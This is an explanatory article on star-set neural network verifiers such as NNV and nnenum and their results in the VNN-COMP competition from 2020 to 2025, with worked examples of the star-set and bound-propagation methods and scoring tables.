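# NNV and other star-set verifiers in the neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP), 2020–2026

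## The competition, the star-set tools and how they work

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. The first edition took place in 2020 and the seventh in Lisbon in July 2026. A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel. Testing sample pictures can find one where the label changes, but no number of samples can show that it never does, so a verifier has to consider the whole set of pictures at once.

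Several entrants verify networks with star sets, which describe an infinite set of points by a centre, some directions and linear constraints. The main ones are NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University. Their strongest rival, alpha-beta-CROWN, instead passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor.

### Rules and scoring

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The entrant's program answers "proved" if no allowed input breaks the property and "violated" if some allowed input does, in which case it must also supply that input as a counterexample. If it can't establish either, it answers "unknown" or runs out of time. The property file describes the conditions a counterexample must satisfy, so the competition's tables call a proved instance "unsat" (no allowed input satisfies them)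 and a violated one "sat".

A benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total up to six hours, enough for 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run every program themselves on rented Amazon machines. Teams choose among three machine types of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor.

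The current scoring dates from 2024, when the organisers dropped the bonus that earlier editions had given for speed, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2024). A correct answer, proved or violated, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) give the same figures for the next two editions. A correct answer therefore earns the same score at any point within the time limit, and one mistake cancels fifteen correct answers. In principle, both rules suit a slow and careful method.

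The organisers then scale each benchmark so that its best tool gets 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) ÷ (the best tool's points)

A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores. Each benchmark counts for at most 100 points regardless of its size, which gives small benchmarks a lot of weight. In 2026, safenlp had 1,080 instances and cersyve had 12. If the best tool solves every instance, one more correct answer is worth about 8.3 points in cersyve and 0.09 in safenlp. A tool can also score 100 on a benchmark by solving only five instances out of a hundred, if no other tool solves more.

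Since 2024 the competition has divided its benchmarks into two tracks. The regular track contains those that at least half of the entrants vote for, and the extended track contains the rest. The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so raw totals from different years are not comparable. A tool's share of the maximum score, which is 100 points per regular benchmark, is a better basis for comparison.

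Nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the input breaks the property, they penalise the tool that answered "proved". A false proof can therefore go unpunished if no competitor finds a counterexample.

Rounding complicates checking a counterexample, because both the verifiers and the reference software compute with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues report that for 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its 10 points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

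### Who made the tools

Stanley Bak and P. S. Duggirala used star sets in 2017 to analyse large linear systems. In 2019, Hoang-Dung Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues brought them to neural networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Tran was also first author of two papers that followed in 2020. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues) extended the method to image networks, and *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues) presented the NNV software, a MATLAB toolbox.

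nnenum came out of the same circle. Bak wrote it, in Python, and its algorithm appears in Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, where Tran is second author. The nnenum team's own description in the competition reports credits star sets and ImageStars as its core method. Stars also turn up further afield: NeVer2, a 2024 entrant from the universities of Genoa, Sassari and Kent, uses them to express its queries.

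Tran's part in NNV has shrunk since then, at least as far as author lists show it. Tran is third of four authors on Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *NNV 2.0*, which added recurrent networks and other architectures. A 2024 copy of the tool's repository page, verivital's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, still puts Tran at the head of its contributors. But the eleven authors of the latest version, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, do not include Tran, and neither do the teams that entered NNV in the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Those teams all came from Vanderbilt:

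| Edition | NNV team |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Diego Manzanas Lopez, Samuel Sasaki, Taylor T. Johnson |
| 2025 | Diego Manzanas Lopez, Navid Hashemi, Samuel Sasaki, Taylor T. Johnson |
| 2026 | Samuel Sasaki, Anne M. Tumlin, Ben Wooding, Taylor T. Johnson |

NNV's competition results therefore reflect both the methods from papers that Tran led and years of other people's code and choices about how to run the tool. In 2026, the same two groups entered newer programs that also use star sets, n2v from Vanderbilt and Vibecheck from Stony Brook.

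Johnson and Bak also help to run VNN-COMP, which lists them as general chairs. Their overlapping roles could influence the scores only to a limited extent, because the benchmarks and results are public and anyone can re-run the counterexamples.

### Star sets and linear layers

A star set is the set of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the centre, the vᵢ are basis vectors, and the αᵢ are weights that can take any values that satisfy the linear constraints encoded by the matrix C and the vector d. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be described this way.

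The point of the format is what happens in a linear layer. Such a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. For a point of the star,

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + αₘ(Wvₘ).

The result is another star, with centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wvᵢ and the same constraints as before. This step is exact and takes only a few matrix multiplications. A polyhedron stored as a list of inequalities on x is harder to map, because the program generally has to convert it to a list of corners and back, which becomes very slow in high dimensions. On the networks that Tran and colleagues tested in the 2019 paper, exact analysis with stars ran on average more than 70 times faster than their earlier polyhedron-based method.

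Cutting a star also takes little computation. To keep only the points x with Hx ≤ g, the program leaves c and the vᵢ unchanged and adds the constraint (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, where V is the matrix whose columns are the vᵢ.

An ImageStar is a star set with images in place of vectors. In an example from Tran and colleagues, one pixel of a 4 × 4 grey image may change by up to 2 in either direction. The centre is the original image, and the single basis image is zero except at that pixel. Convolution, the basic operation of image networks, is linear, so the program applies the filter to the centre and to each basis image, adding the bias only to the centre. Average pooling and batch normalisation work in much the same way. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch, and it can't be handled this way because which pixel is largest may depend on the weights. NNV3 extends the idea to video and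 graphs, and Tumlin and colleagues define all these types of set by the formula above.

### The ReLU step, exact and approximate

Most of the networks in the competition alternate linear layers with ReLU, the function max(0, z), which each neuron applies to its value z. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that z takes over the star. If l ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, so the program sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. The hard case is l < 0 < u, where z can take either sign.

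Exact reachability then splits the star in two. One half gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged, while the other gets z ≤ 0 and has its z coordinate set to zero. Each half is a star, and together they contain exactly the outputs that can occur. The next neuron may split each half again, so N neurons that can take either sign give at most 2^N stars.

The real number of stars can fall far below that bound on ACAS Xu, the standard test case. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, so the bound is 2^300 stars, but Tran and colleagues ended up with 421 on one network and one set of inputs. They then tested a property that the network violates, and 60 of the 421 stars reached the forbidden region. Because a star's weights mean the same thing at the output as at the input, they could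 compute the complete set of counterexamples from those 60 stars in about a second. The competition requires only one counterexample, so finding the complete set earns no extra points.

Approximate reachability keeps a single star. For each neuron with l < 0 < u it adds a new variable y, which stands for the neuron's output, under three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of output against input, the true function is a line with a bend at zero, and the three constraints enclose it in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains it. The star gains one variable and three constraints per undecided neuron, whereas the exact method might double the number of stars. However, the triangle contains combinations of z and y that the network never produces. If the enlarged set does not touch the forbidden region, the property is proved. If it does, the result is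 inconclusive, because the network may never produce the points in the overlap.

In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues ran both versions on two ACAS Xu properties for all 45 networks. They also ran a zonotope method, which restricts each weight to a fixed interval and so cannot represent constraints between weights.

| Property | Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
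| 3 | Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 |
| 3 | Approximate star | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| 3 | Zonotope | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 |
| 4 | Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 470 |
| 4 | Approximate star | 32 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| 4 | Zonotope | 1 | 0 | 44 | 5 |

The approximate star proved around two thirds of the instances in about a twenty-fifth of the time. It could not report a violation by itself, so NNV pairs it with a simulation-based search for counterexamples.

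### A worked example

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x). The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0.2. This holds because the output is x − 2x = −x when x is positive, and both terms are zero otherwise, so the maximum is 0.

The exact method starts from a star with centre 0, basis vector 1 and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first linear layer turns x into (x, 2x), so the centre becomes (0, 0) and the basis vector (1, 2). The first neuron ranges from −1 to 1, so the method must split the star in two. The basis vector stays (1, 2) in the half with α ≥ 0 and becomes (0, 2) in the half with α ≤ 0.

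The second neuron's value runs from 0 to 2 in the first half, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and from −2 to 0 in the second half, so ReLU sets it to zero. Neither half splits again, so the analysis ends with two stars, although two neurons can produce up to four. The output is −α on the first star, where α is between 0 and 1, and 0 on the second. The maximum output is therefore 0, which proves the property.

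The approximate method adds y₁ for ReLU(x), with l = −1 and u = 1, and y₂ for ReLU(2x), with l = −2 and u = 2:

- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 2x, y₂ ≤ x + 1

It then looks for the largest value of y₁ − y₂. At x = 0 the constraints permit y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0, which gives 0.5. This is the maximum, because the upper bound on y₁ falls as x decreases from 0, and the lower bound on y₂ rises faster than the upper bound on y₁ as x increases. Since 0.5 exceeds 0.2, the property stays undecided. The real network outputs 0 at x = 0, so that point is not a counterexample.

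Without the constraint y₂ ≥ 2x, the estimate would be even worse, reaching 1 at x = 1. DeepPoly, a bounding method from ETH Zurich, has roughly this limitation because it keeps only one of the two lower constraints for each neuron. Splitting the input range at zero and running the approximate method on each half would give the exact answer, since neither neuron changes sign within a half. Branch and bound, which many of the other entrants use, is based on this kind of splitting.

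### Where the time goes

The ranges in the example are easy to read off because there is only one weight. In a real network, there are many weights, tied together by constraints, so finding a neuron's lowest or highest value over a star means solving a linear program, that is, minimising or maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. The basic method solves two linear programs for each neuron, one for l and one for u, and more at the end to check whether an output star meets the forbidden region. In exact analysis, the verifier repeats this work for every star. In both versions, the later linear programs take longer to solve because the constraints have accumulated.

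Tran and colleagues estimate in the ImageStar paper that if one linear program takes a hundredth of a second, finding the range of every pixel in a 224 × 224 × 32 layer takes about ten hours. When they timed their analysis of VGG19, an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters, the ReLU and max-pooling layers accounted for nearly all of the running time, while the convolutional and fully connected layers took little.

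The exact and approximate methods verified properties of VGG19, but only for extremely small input sets. For one of these sets, the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the approximate method took 197. For others, the two took nearly the same time. Where the network did misclassify, the exact method found the violation, while the approximate method was inconclusive. The paper acknowledges that all methods of the time, including its own, could handle large networks only when the input set was small.

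Much of the later work on these tools is about avoiding linear programs. A quick first step is to estimate a neuron's range from the separate range of each weight, ignoring the constraints that link them. If the estimated range is all positive or all negative, the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program for that neuron. Bak and colleagues refined this by carrying a zonotope along with each star. The zonotope always contains the star, and its extreme values can be computed with a simple sum. They also carried one concrete point. If the neuron is positive at that point, the verifier needs only one linear program to check whether it can also be negative.

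Their plain version solved about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu instances, with a ten-minute limit on each. Following one path to the end before starting the next raised that to about 120, mostly because it reached violations sooner, and the two shortcuts together raised it to about 145. With further refinements and twelve parallel threads, they solved all 180 on a laptop. In slides from the same year, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) also suggests choosing between splitting and the triangle for each neuron, since neither is always better.

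NNV 2.0 adopted the zonotope check and also offers "relaxed" stars, which solve only some of the linear programs and estimate the remaining ranges. On small networks, this can lose many proofs while saving little time. In tests by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues on ACAS Xu property 3, skipping a quarter of the linear programs reduced the number of proofs from 29 to 8 but the running time only from 0.64 to 0.62 seconds. Relaxed stars were meant for much larger networks, where solving the linear programs takes up more of the running time.

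Parallel hardware also helps, because the stars can be processed independently. On one ACAS Xu instance in the 2019 paper, the exact method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten. Reluplex, an older solver and the forerunner of Marabou, took 653 seconds. The paper's headline result, that the exact method is about 19 times faster than Reluplex, comes from running it on 90 cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel computing.

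Bak and colleagues' comparison of nnenum with NNV's exact mode shows most clearly how much running time depends on the implementation. On one property, both programs explored the same 338,600 paths through the network, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88.

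## The entries of 2020 to 2023, against ERAN, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN

nnenum outperformed NNV in the competition as well. It placed higher in both ranked editions that the two entered in this period, and it reached fourth place in 2022. Neither came close to alpha-beta-CROWN, which won all three ranked editions. ERAN and Marabou, two verifiers built on other methods, also finished ahead of both star-set tools in 2021.

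| Edition | NNV | nnenum | ERAN | Marabou | alpha-beta-CROWN | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | planned | entered | planned | planned | absent | no ranking |
| 2021 | 9th, 57.2 | 8th, 184.6 | 3rd, 643.4 | 5th, 339.0 | 1st, 779.7 | 800 |
| 2022 | absent | 4th, 534.0 | absent | 7th, 372.2 | 1st, 1,274.9 | 1,300 |
| 2023 | 6th, 176.4 | 5th, 441.9 | absent | 2nd, 594.1 | 1st, 930.9 | 1,000 |

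NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page lists entries for 2021 and 2023 but none for 2020 or 2022. The organisers' reports agree for the three ranked years, 2021 to 2023. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 entrants, and NNV is not among them. Whether NNV entered in 2020 is less clear. Bak's slides from that year name NNV, ERAN and Marabou among 18 tools whose teams had planned before the pandemic to enter, but only eight teams took part. NNV may have dropped out, or its page may be incomplete.

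### 2020: a trial without a ranking

The first edition had no winner. SAIL, the Imperial College London group that entered the tools Venus and VeriNet, said the edition's main aim was to standardise and share benchmarks. Each team ran its own tool on its own machine and reported the results. The running times are not comparable because the machines had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory (Brix, Müller and colleagues, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, 2023).

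nnenum did best on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks. Six tools submitted results for its 186 instances, and Bak, in *nnenum*, the tool's repository page, reports that nnenum was the only one to settle them all, each in under 10 seconds. In 2017 some of these instances had taken days and others had never finished. Bak (2021), in the paper *nnenum*, adds that the tool sometimes beat its rivals by orders of magnitude. Better hardware could explain part of such a gap, but probably not all of it.

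Bak describes nnenum only as one of the best tools on the image benchmarks. The 2021 edition offers a fairer comparison, because the organisers ran every tool themselves and reused two of the 2020 image networks, along with a larger new one. These networks, which classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, made up the cifar2020 benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 190 of its instances, ERAN 150, nnenum 75 and NNV 6. ERAN was fastest or tied for fastest on 132 instances, and nnenum on none.

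### 2021: common machines and the first ranking

Twelve teams entered in 2021. They chose between two Amazon machines of similar cost, one with 48 virtual processor cores and the other with 8 cores and a graphics processor. NNV, nnenum and Marabou ran without a graphics processor, while ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN used one. All neural networks now came in ONNX, a common file format, and all properties in VNN-LIB, a text format for constraints on inputs and outputs. Until then, nnenum had needed its properties written as Python scripts.

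A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100, but a violation that a simple search could find was worth only 1 point. The scoring also rewarded speed, with 2 extra points for the fastest tool on each instance and 1 for the second fastest. The organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time and counted any time under one second as one second, so several tools could share the bonus.

The speed bonus decided first place on ACAS Xu. nnenum, VeriNet, alpha-beta-CROWN and OVAL, a tool from Oxford, each solved 185 of the 186 instances. But nnenum was fastest or joint fastest on 155 of them and alpha-beta-CROWN on 67, so nnenum scored 1,910 points and alpha-beta-CROWN 1,732. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists the times for one hard instance. nnenum took 6.4 seconds and alpha-beta-CROWN 64.8, while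 ERAN and Marabou reached the 116-second limit and NNV gave no answer.

nnenum entered only two other scored benchmarks, and did less well on both. It solved 47 instances of mnistfc, which uses classifiers of handwritten digits, against 70 for alpha-beta-CROWN. On the image networks of oval21 it solved 3, against 14. That left it eighth overall with 23% of the maximum score.

NNV earned points on three benchmarks, solving 29 instances in ACAS Xu, 27 in mnistfc and 10 in eran, another set of digit classifiers. It also entered oval21 and verivital, but penalties cancelled its points on both. It did not enter the image benchmarks cifar10_resnet and marabou-cifar10, or nn4sys, which tests networks for database indexing.

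All 141 of NNV's correct answers were proofs, whereas nnenum found 73 violations. NNV earned the full speed bonus on each of its 29 ACAS Xu proofs. It therefore appears to have used the approximate star method, which is fast but can't establish a violation, although the team's description of the entry mentions only exact reachability.

NNV also gave 12 answers that the organisers judged wrong. Judging by the scores, seven of these were in verivital, a benchmark of 60 instances that NNV's own team had proposed. Several other tools found violations in seven of the instances and proved all or nearly all of the other 53. NNV got credit for 53 proofs and penalties on the remaining seven instances, so it seems to have answered "proved" every time.

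The 2021 rules did not require counterexamples. In the published benchmark scores, the organisers treated an answer as wrong when one tool disagreed with all the others, though Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the lone tool could have been right. That seems unlikely for verivital, where five other tools each reported seven violations. nnenum had no wrong answers, while Marabou had 26, all in the same benchmark, apparently because it reported violations where other tools had proofs.

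### How alpha-beta-CROWN works

alpha-beta-CROWN came first in six of the eight scored benchmarks in 2021. Instead of keeping a set of points for each layer, it computes a single linear bound on the network's output and tightens it until the property follows:

1. For each neuron whose value z can take either sign, it encloses ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle that approximate stars use. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
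2. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by one of its lines, until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs alone. If each input has its own fixed range, the extreme value of that bound is easy to find, because each input sits at one end of its range.
3. It adjusts the α values by gradient steps, the same technique that trains neural networks. Any choice of α gives a valid bound, so it can stop whenever the bound is good enough.
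4. If the property is still undecided, it starts branch and bound. It picks a neuron, splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, and bounds each case. The extra constraint enters the bound with a weight β ≥ 0, which it also tunes by gradient steps. It processes many of these cases together in a batch on the graphics processor.

The small network from the worked example shows how this compares with stars. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 0.2. Since ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(2x) ≥ 2αx,

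output ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − 2α)x.

The largest value of this bound is 0.5 + |0.5 − 2α|. It is 1 at α = 0, but gradient steps move α towards 0.25, where it is 0.5. The approximate star method reached the same value by linear programming.

Because 0.5 is still above 0.2, the verifier splits on the first neuron. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is just x, and adding βx keeps the upper bound valid because βx can't be negative:

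output ≤ x − 2αx + βx = (1 − 2α + β)x.

Setting α and β to 1 gives an upper bound of 0. When x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the bound becomes −(2α + β)x, which is also 0 if α and β are 0. Both bounds are below 0.2, which proves the property.

Most of this work consists of matrix multiplications and convolutions, which run very quickly on a graphics processor. Linear programs are much harder to speed up this way, because solving one usually takes a long series of steps that depend on one another. This puts the star method at a disadvantage on large image networks, such as the larger one in cifar10_resnet, which has over 14,000 neurons. alpha-beta-CROWN solved 58 of that benchmark's 72 instances, and neither star-set tool entered it.

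alpha-beta-CROWN's developers note that the faster method can give tighter bounds than a typical linear-programming verifier if they tune the bounds for the middle layers together with the final one. They still used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on four of the 2021 benchmarks where the networks were small enough for it to help.

### ERAN and Marabou

ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, also computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, but adds constraints that link several neurons at once. It then passes Gurobi either a linear program or a mixed-integer program, which uses yes-or-no variables to record whether a neuron is above or below zero. ERAN guards its own calculations against rounding errors, which makes them slower, but Gurobi's calculations are not protected.

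Marabou treats the network as a system of constraints and searches for values that satisfy them and break the property. It first narrows the range of each neuron with DeepPoly, then splits ReLUs into cases and divides the cases among processor cores. In 2021 it also used some of the cores to solve a mixed-integer version of the problem with Gurobi.

In 2021, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 766 instances, ERAN 656 and Marabou 364. ERAN shared third place with OVAL because their order depended on how the organisers measured start-up time and judged wrong answers.

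### 2022: nnenum without NNV

ERAN did not return in 2022, but ETH Zurich entered MN-BaB, which came second. Duong and colleagues, who developed the verifier NeuralSAT, call MN-BaB the successor to ERAN. nnenum ran on a 64-core machine without a graphics processor and came fourth, behind three tools that combined bound propagation with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors. Another star-based entry, AVeriNN from Kansas State University, first merges similar neurons to shrink the network and then uses a variant of star sets called interval star sets. Its team described it as an unoptimised proof of concept, and it came last of the 11 entrants.

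The organisers kept the speed bonus and the 100-point penalty, but now required a counterexample for every reported violation. nnenum had no wrong answers and earned 41% of the maximum score. It entered nine of the 13 benchmarks that counted towards the total:

| 2022 benchmark | What the networks do | Solved by nnenum | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| collins_rul_cnn | Predict wear in aircraft parts | 61 | 60 |
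| reach_prob_density | Estimate probability densities | 36 | 36 |
| rl_benchmarks | Control simple simulated systems | 294 | 296 |
| vggnet16 | Classify large photographs | 12 | 15 |
| mnist_fc | Classify handwritten digits | 59 | 84 |
| tllverifybench | Compute random functions of two inputs | 22 | 32 |
| nn4sys | Index databases and estimate query sizes | 23 | 152 |
| oval21 | Classify small photographs | 4 | 26 |
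| cifar_biasfield | Classify photographs under uneven lighting | 4 | 70 |

nnenum came first on collins_rul_cnn and reach_prob_density. On the latter it tied with alpha-beta-CROWN on instances solved and won by five bonus points. It also solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, one more than alpha-beta-CROWN, but the organisers did not score that benchmark in 2022.

The small instances in vggnet16 suit star methods, as with VGG19, which helps explain nnenum's result on a network with 138 million parameters. The instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes in more than 95,000 input values. nnenum could run the network only because Bak had added a step that rewrites max pooling as several ReLU layers. Instances with few inputs can still be hard. nnenum solved very little of cifar_biasfield, which has only 16 inputs but uses networks with about 45,000 neurons. It did not enter the four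 remaining benchmarks. Three of them used residual networks, where some connections skip layers, and the fourth used networks that label each pixel of a photograph.

Marabou fell to seventh, with one wrong answer. It entered only six benchmarks, which hurt its score because a tool gets no points for a benchmark it skips. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours tools that support every benchmark, and suggest that this may discourage new teams.

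### 2023: both star-set tools return

In 2023 the organisers dropped the speed bonus and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 to 150 points (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). The current scoring therefore dates from 2023, a year earlier than the wording of the 2024 report suggests.

NNV returned, and its team included Tran for the only time in the ranked editions. The tool now began by testing sample inputs for a counterexample, then tried relaxed stars, then a tighter approximation, and finally exact analysis where possible. The team used the same procedure for every benchmark. NNV found 60 violations, up from none in 2021, and its ACAS Xu total rose from 29 to 95.

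nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances on the same type of machine. It had also moved closer to its rivals' methods: its developers had added linear bounds of the kind that DeepPoly and CROWN use, alongside its zonotopes. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, with a dash where it has no result.

| 2023 benchmark | NNV | nnenum | Marabou | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
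| acasxu | 95 | 186 | 181 | 185 |
| cgan | 14 | 17 | 13 | 21 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 23 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| dist_shift | 4 | – | 60 | 72 |
| nn4sys | 2 | 22 | 34 | 194 |
| tllverifybench | 17 | 18 | 22 | 32 |
| vggnet16 | – | 14 | 3 | 15 |
| traffic_signs_recognition | – | – | 19 | 42 |
| vit | – | – | 200 | 79 |
| ml4acopf | – | – | – | 19 |

NNV earned points on acasxu, cgan (image generators), dist_shift (digit classifiers under realistic distortions) and tllverifybench. It had no result on four other benchmarks because it did not enter them. Three of those used operations beyond ordinary ReLU layers: traffic_signs_recognition had networks with weights restricted to +1 and −1, vit had small vision transformers, and ml4acopf had power-grid models with sines and cosines.

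NNV lost its points on the remaining two benchmarks to penalties, 27 of them in collins_rul_cnn and 8 in nn4sys. On collins_rul_cnn it earned 230 points for 23 proofs and lost 4,050, which the organisers counted as a benchmark score of zero. Without the penalties, its benchmark score would have been 37. The other tools found exactly 27 violations there, so NNV evidently failed on all of them. It may have reported the properties as proved, or reported violations without a valid counterexample, which carried the same penalty. nnenum had no wrong answers, as in 2021 and 2022.

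Marabou's second place depended on the 100 points it received for vit, where it claimed proofs for all 200 instances. After the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN's team found that Marabou could declare false properties proved on vit, because Gurobi sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when there should have been one. Without those points, Marabou would have come fourth, still ahead of nnenum.

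nnenum's fifth place partly reflects how few benchmarks it entered. It averaged about 74 points on the six it did enter, compared with 93 for alpha-beta-CROWN, 66 for Marabou and 29 for NNV. Teams choose their own benchmarks, so this average flatters a specialised tool, but NNV also entered six, and five of them were the same as nnenum's.

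## The entries of 2024 and 2025: a sequence of methods and a dispute over counterexamples

NNV and nnenum finished next to each other in both 2024 and 2025, well behind alpha-beta-CROWN, which won both editions. In 2024, nnenum came fourth and NNV fifth. In 2025, their order depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples, because 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors under the looser of two checks. The most likely source of those errors is a statistical method that NNV's team added that year.

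### NNV's sequence of methods

In 2023, NNV ran the same procedure on every benchmark. From 2024 the team adapted it to each one, but Brix and colleagues describe a common order:

1. Random search. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. The number is 100 according to veriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP*, a page by the Vanderbilt lab that maintains the tool. This step is cheap, and it can find a violation but never prove a property.
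2. Relaxed approximation. NNV uses relaxed stars, which skip some of the linear programs. This step can prove a property but can't establish a violation.
3. Tighter approximation. NNV skips a linear program only where the zonotope check makes it unnecessary. This takes longer and proves more, but it still can't establish a violation.
4. Exact analysis, where the network is small enough. This step can settle the question either way, but it can be by far the slowest.

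All the steps share one time limit, so a failed approximation leaves less time for exact analysis. The team therefore chose which step to start with for each benchmark, based on the size of the network and of its input. A small network, for example, could go straight to exact analysis. If one solver fails on a linear program, NNV tries a second and then a third.

Random search works better when more of the input set violates the property. A sample of 100 random inputs has a 63% chance of including a counterexample if 1% of the set violates the property, but only a 1% chance if one input in 10,000 does. In 2024, NNV found all 17 known violations in tllverifybench, whose networks have two inputs, although it proved none of the 15 true properties. In tinyimagenet, whose networks classify photographs and take thousands of input values, it found 2 violations, while alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou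 each found 43.

### 2024: no wrong answers, but few solved instances

Eight tools entered in 2024. The newcomers to this account are PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, which both rely largely on zonotopes. The organisers published two rankings for the 12 regular benchmarks, because NeuralSAT and CORA had written their counterexamples in a format that the scoring program did not expect. The program counted many of their correct answers as wrong. An appendix to the competition report gives the corrected scores:

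| Tool | Original place and score | Corrected place and score |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1st, 1,200.0 | 1st, 1,200.0 |
| PyRAT | 2nd, 1,000.8 | 3rd, 1,000.8 |
| Marabou | 3rd, 751.0 | 4th, 751.0 |
| nnenum | 4th, 572.5 | 5th, 572.5 |
| NNV | 5th, 530.0 | 6th, 530.0 |
| NeVer2 | 6th, 262.3 | 8th, 262.3 |
| CORA | 7th, 251.7 | 7th, 439.5 |
| NeuralSAT | 8th, 0 | 2nd, 1,113.1 |

In 2024, NNV earned 44% of the maximum score, up from 18% in 2023. It solved 736 instances on nine benchmarks without a wrong answer. It solved all 62 instances of collins_rul_cnn, where it had received 27 penalties the year before. On dist_shift it solved 56 instances, up from 4, and on ACAS Xu it solved 97, up from 95.

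NNV's best result on a large benchmark came in metaroom, which tests whether image networks still recognise a scene when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. NNV solved 92 of the 100 instances, compared with 98 for alpha-beta-CROWN, 53 for Marabou and 46 for nnenum. Such small movements are likely to change the sign of few neurons, so a single approximate star should lose little precision. This doesn't explain the lower score of nnenum, which also uses ImageStars.

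safenlp shows the opposite pattern. Its two networks classify sentences and have only 30 inputs and 128 ReLU neurons each, which should suit exact analysis. But each instance has a limit of 20 seconds, and NNV solved 331 of 1,080 against nnenum's 963. The same thing happened on ACAS Xu. NNV solved none of the first 45 instances within the 116-second limit, while nnenum proved them in a few seconds each. Exact analysis was clearly feasible on these networks, but NNV's version of it was too slow.

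NNV also took 23.5 seconds to start, longer than any other tool, while nnenum took 0.9 seconds. This should not have lowered NNV's score, since the organisers measured each tool's start-up time and adjusted the time limits to account for it. But it does make NNV's running times look worse, as several of its counterexamples on ACAS Xu took about 26 seconds, most of which was start-up.

nnenum solved 1,398 instances but gave two wrong answers, its first in a ranked edition. Marabou had 403, of which 402 were in safenlp. At least 118 of those must have been reported violations without a valid counterexample, because Marabou did not miss enough real violations to account for them all. The penalties cost it the 62.5 points it would otherwise have earned there, but it would have come third in the original ranking either way.

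### NeVer2

NeVer2 expresses the verification problem with star sets, but its search is closer to branch and bound. It passes symbolic bounds through the network to find the neurons that can take either sign. If the resulting set overlaps the forbidden region, it searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits on one of those neurons and repeats the process, giving priority to neurons in early layers or those where the approximation is loosest.

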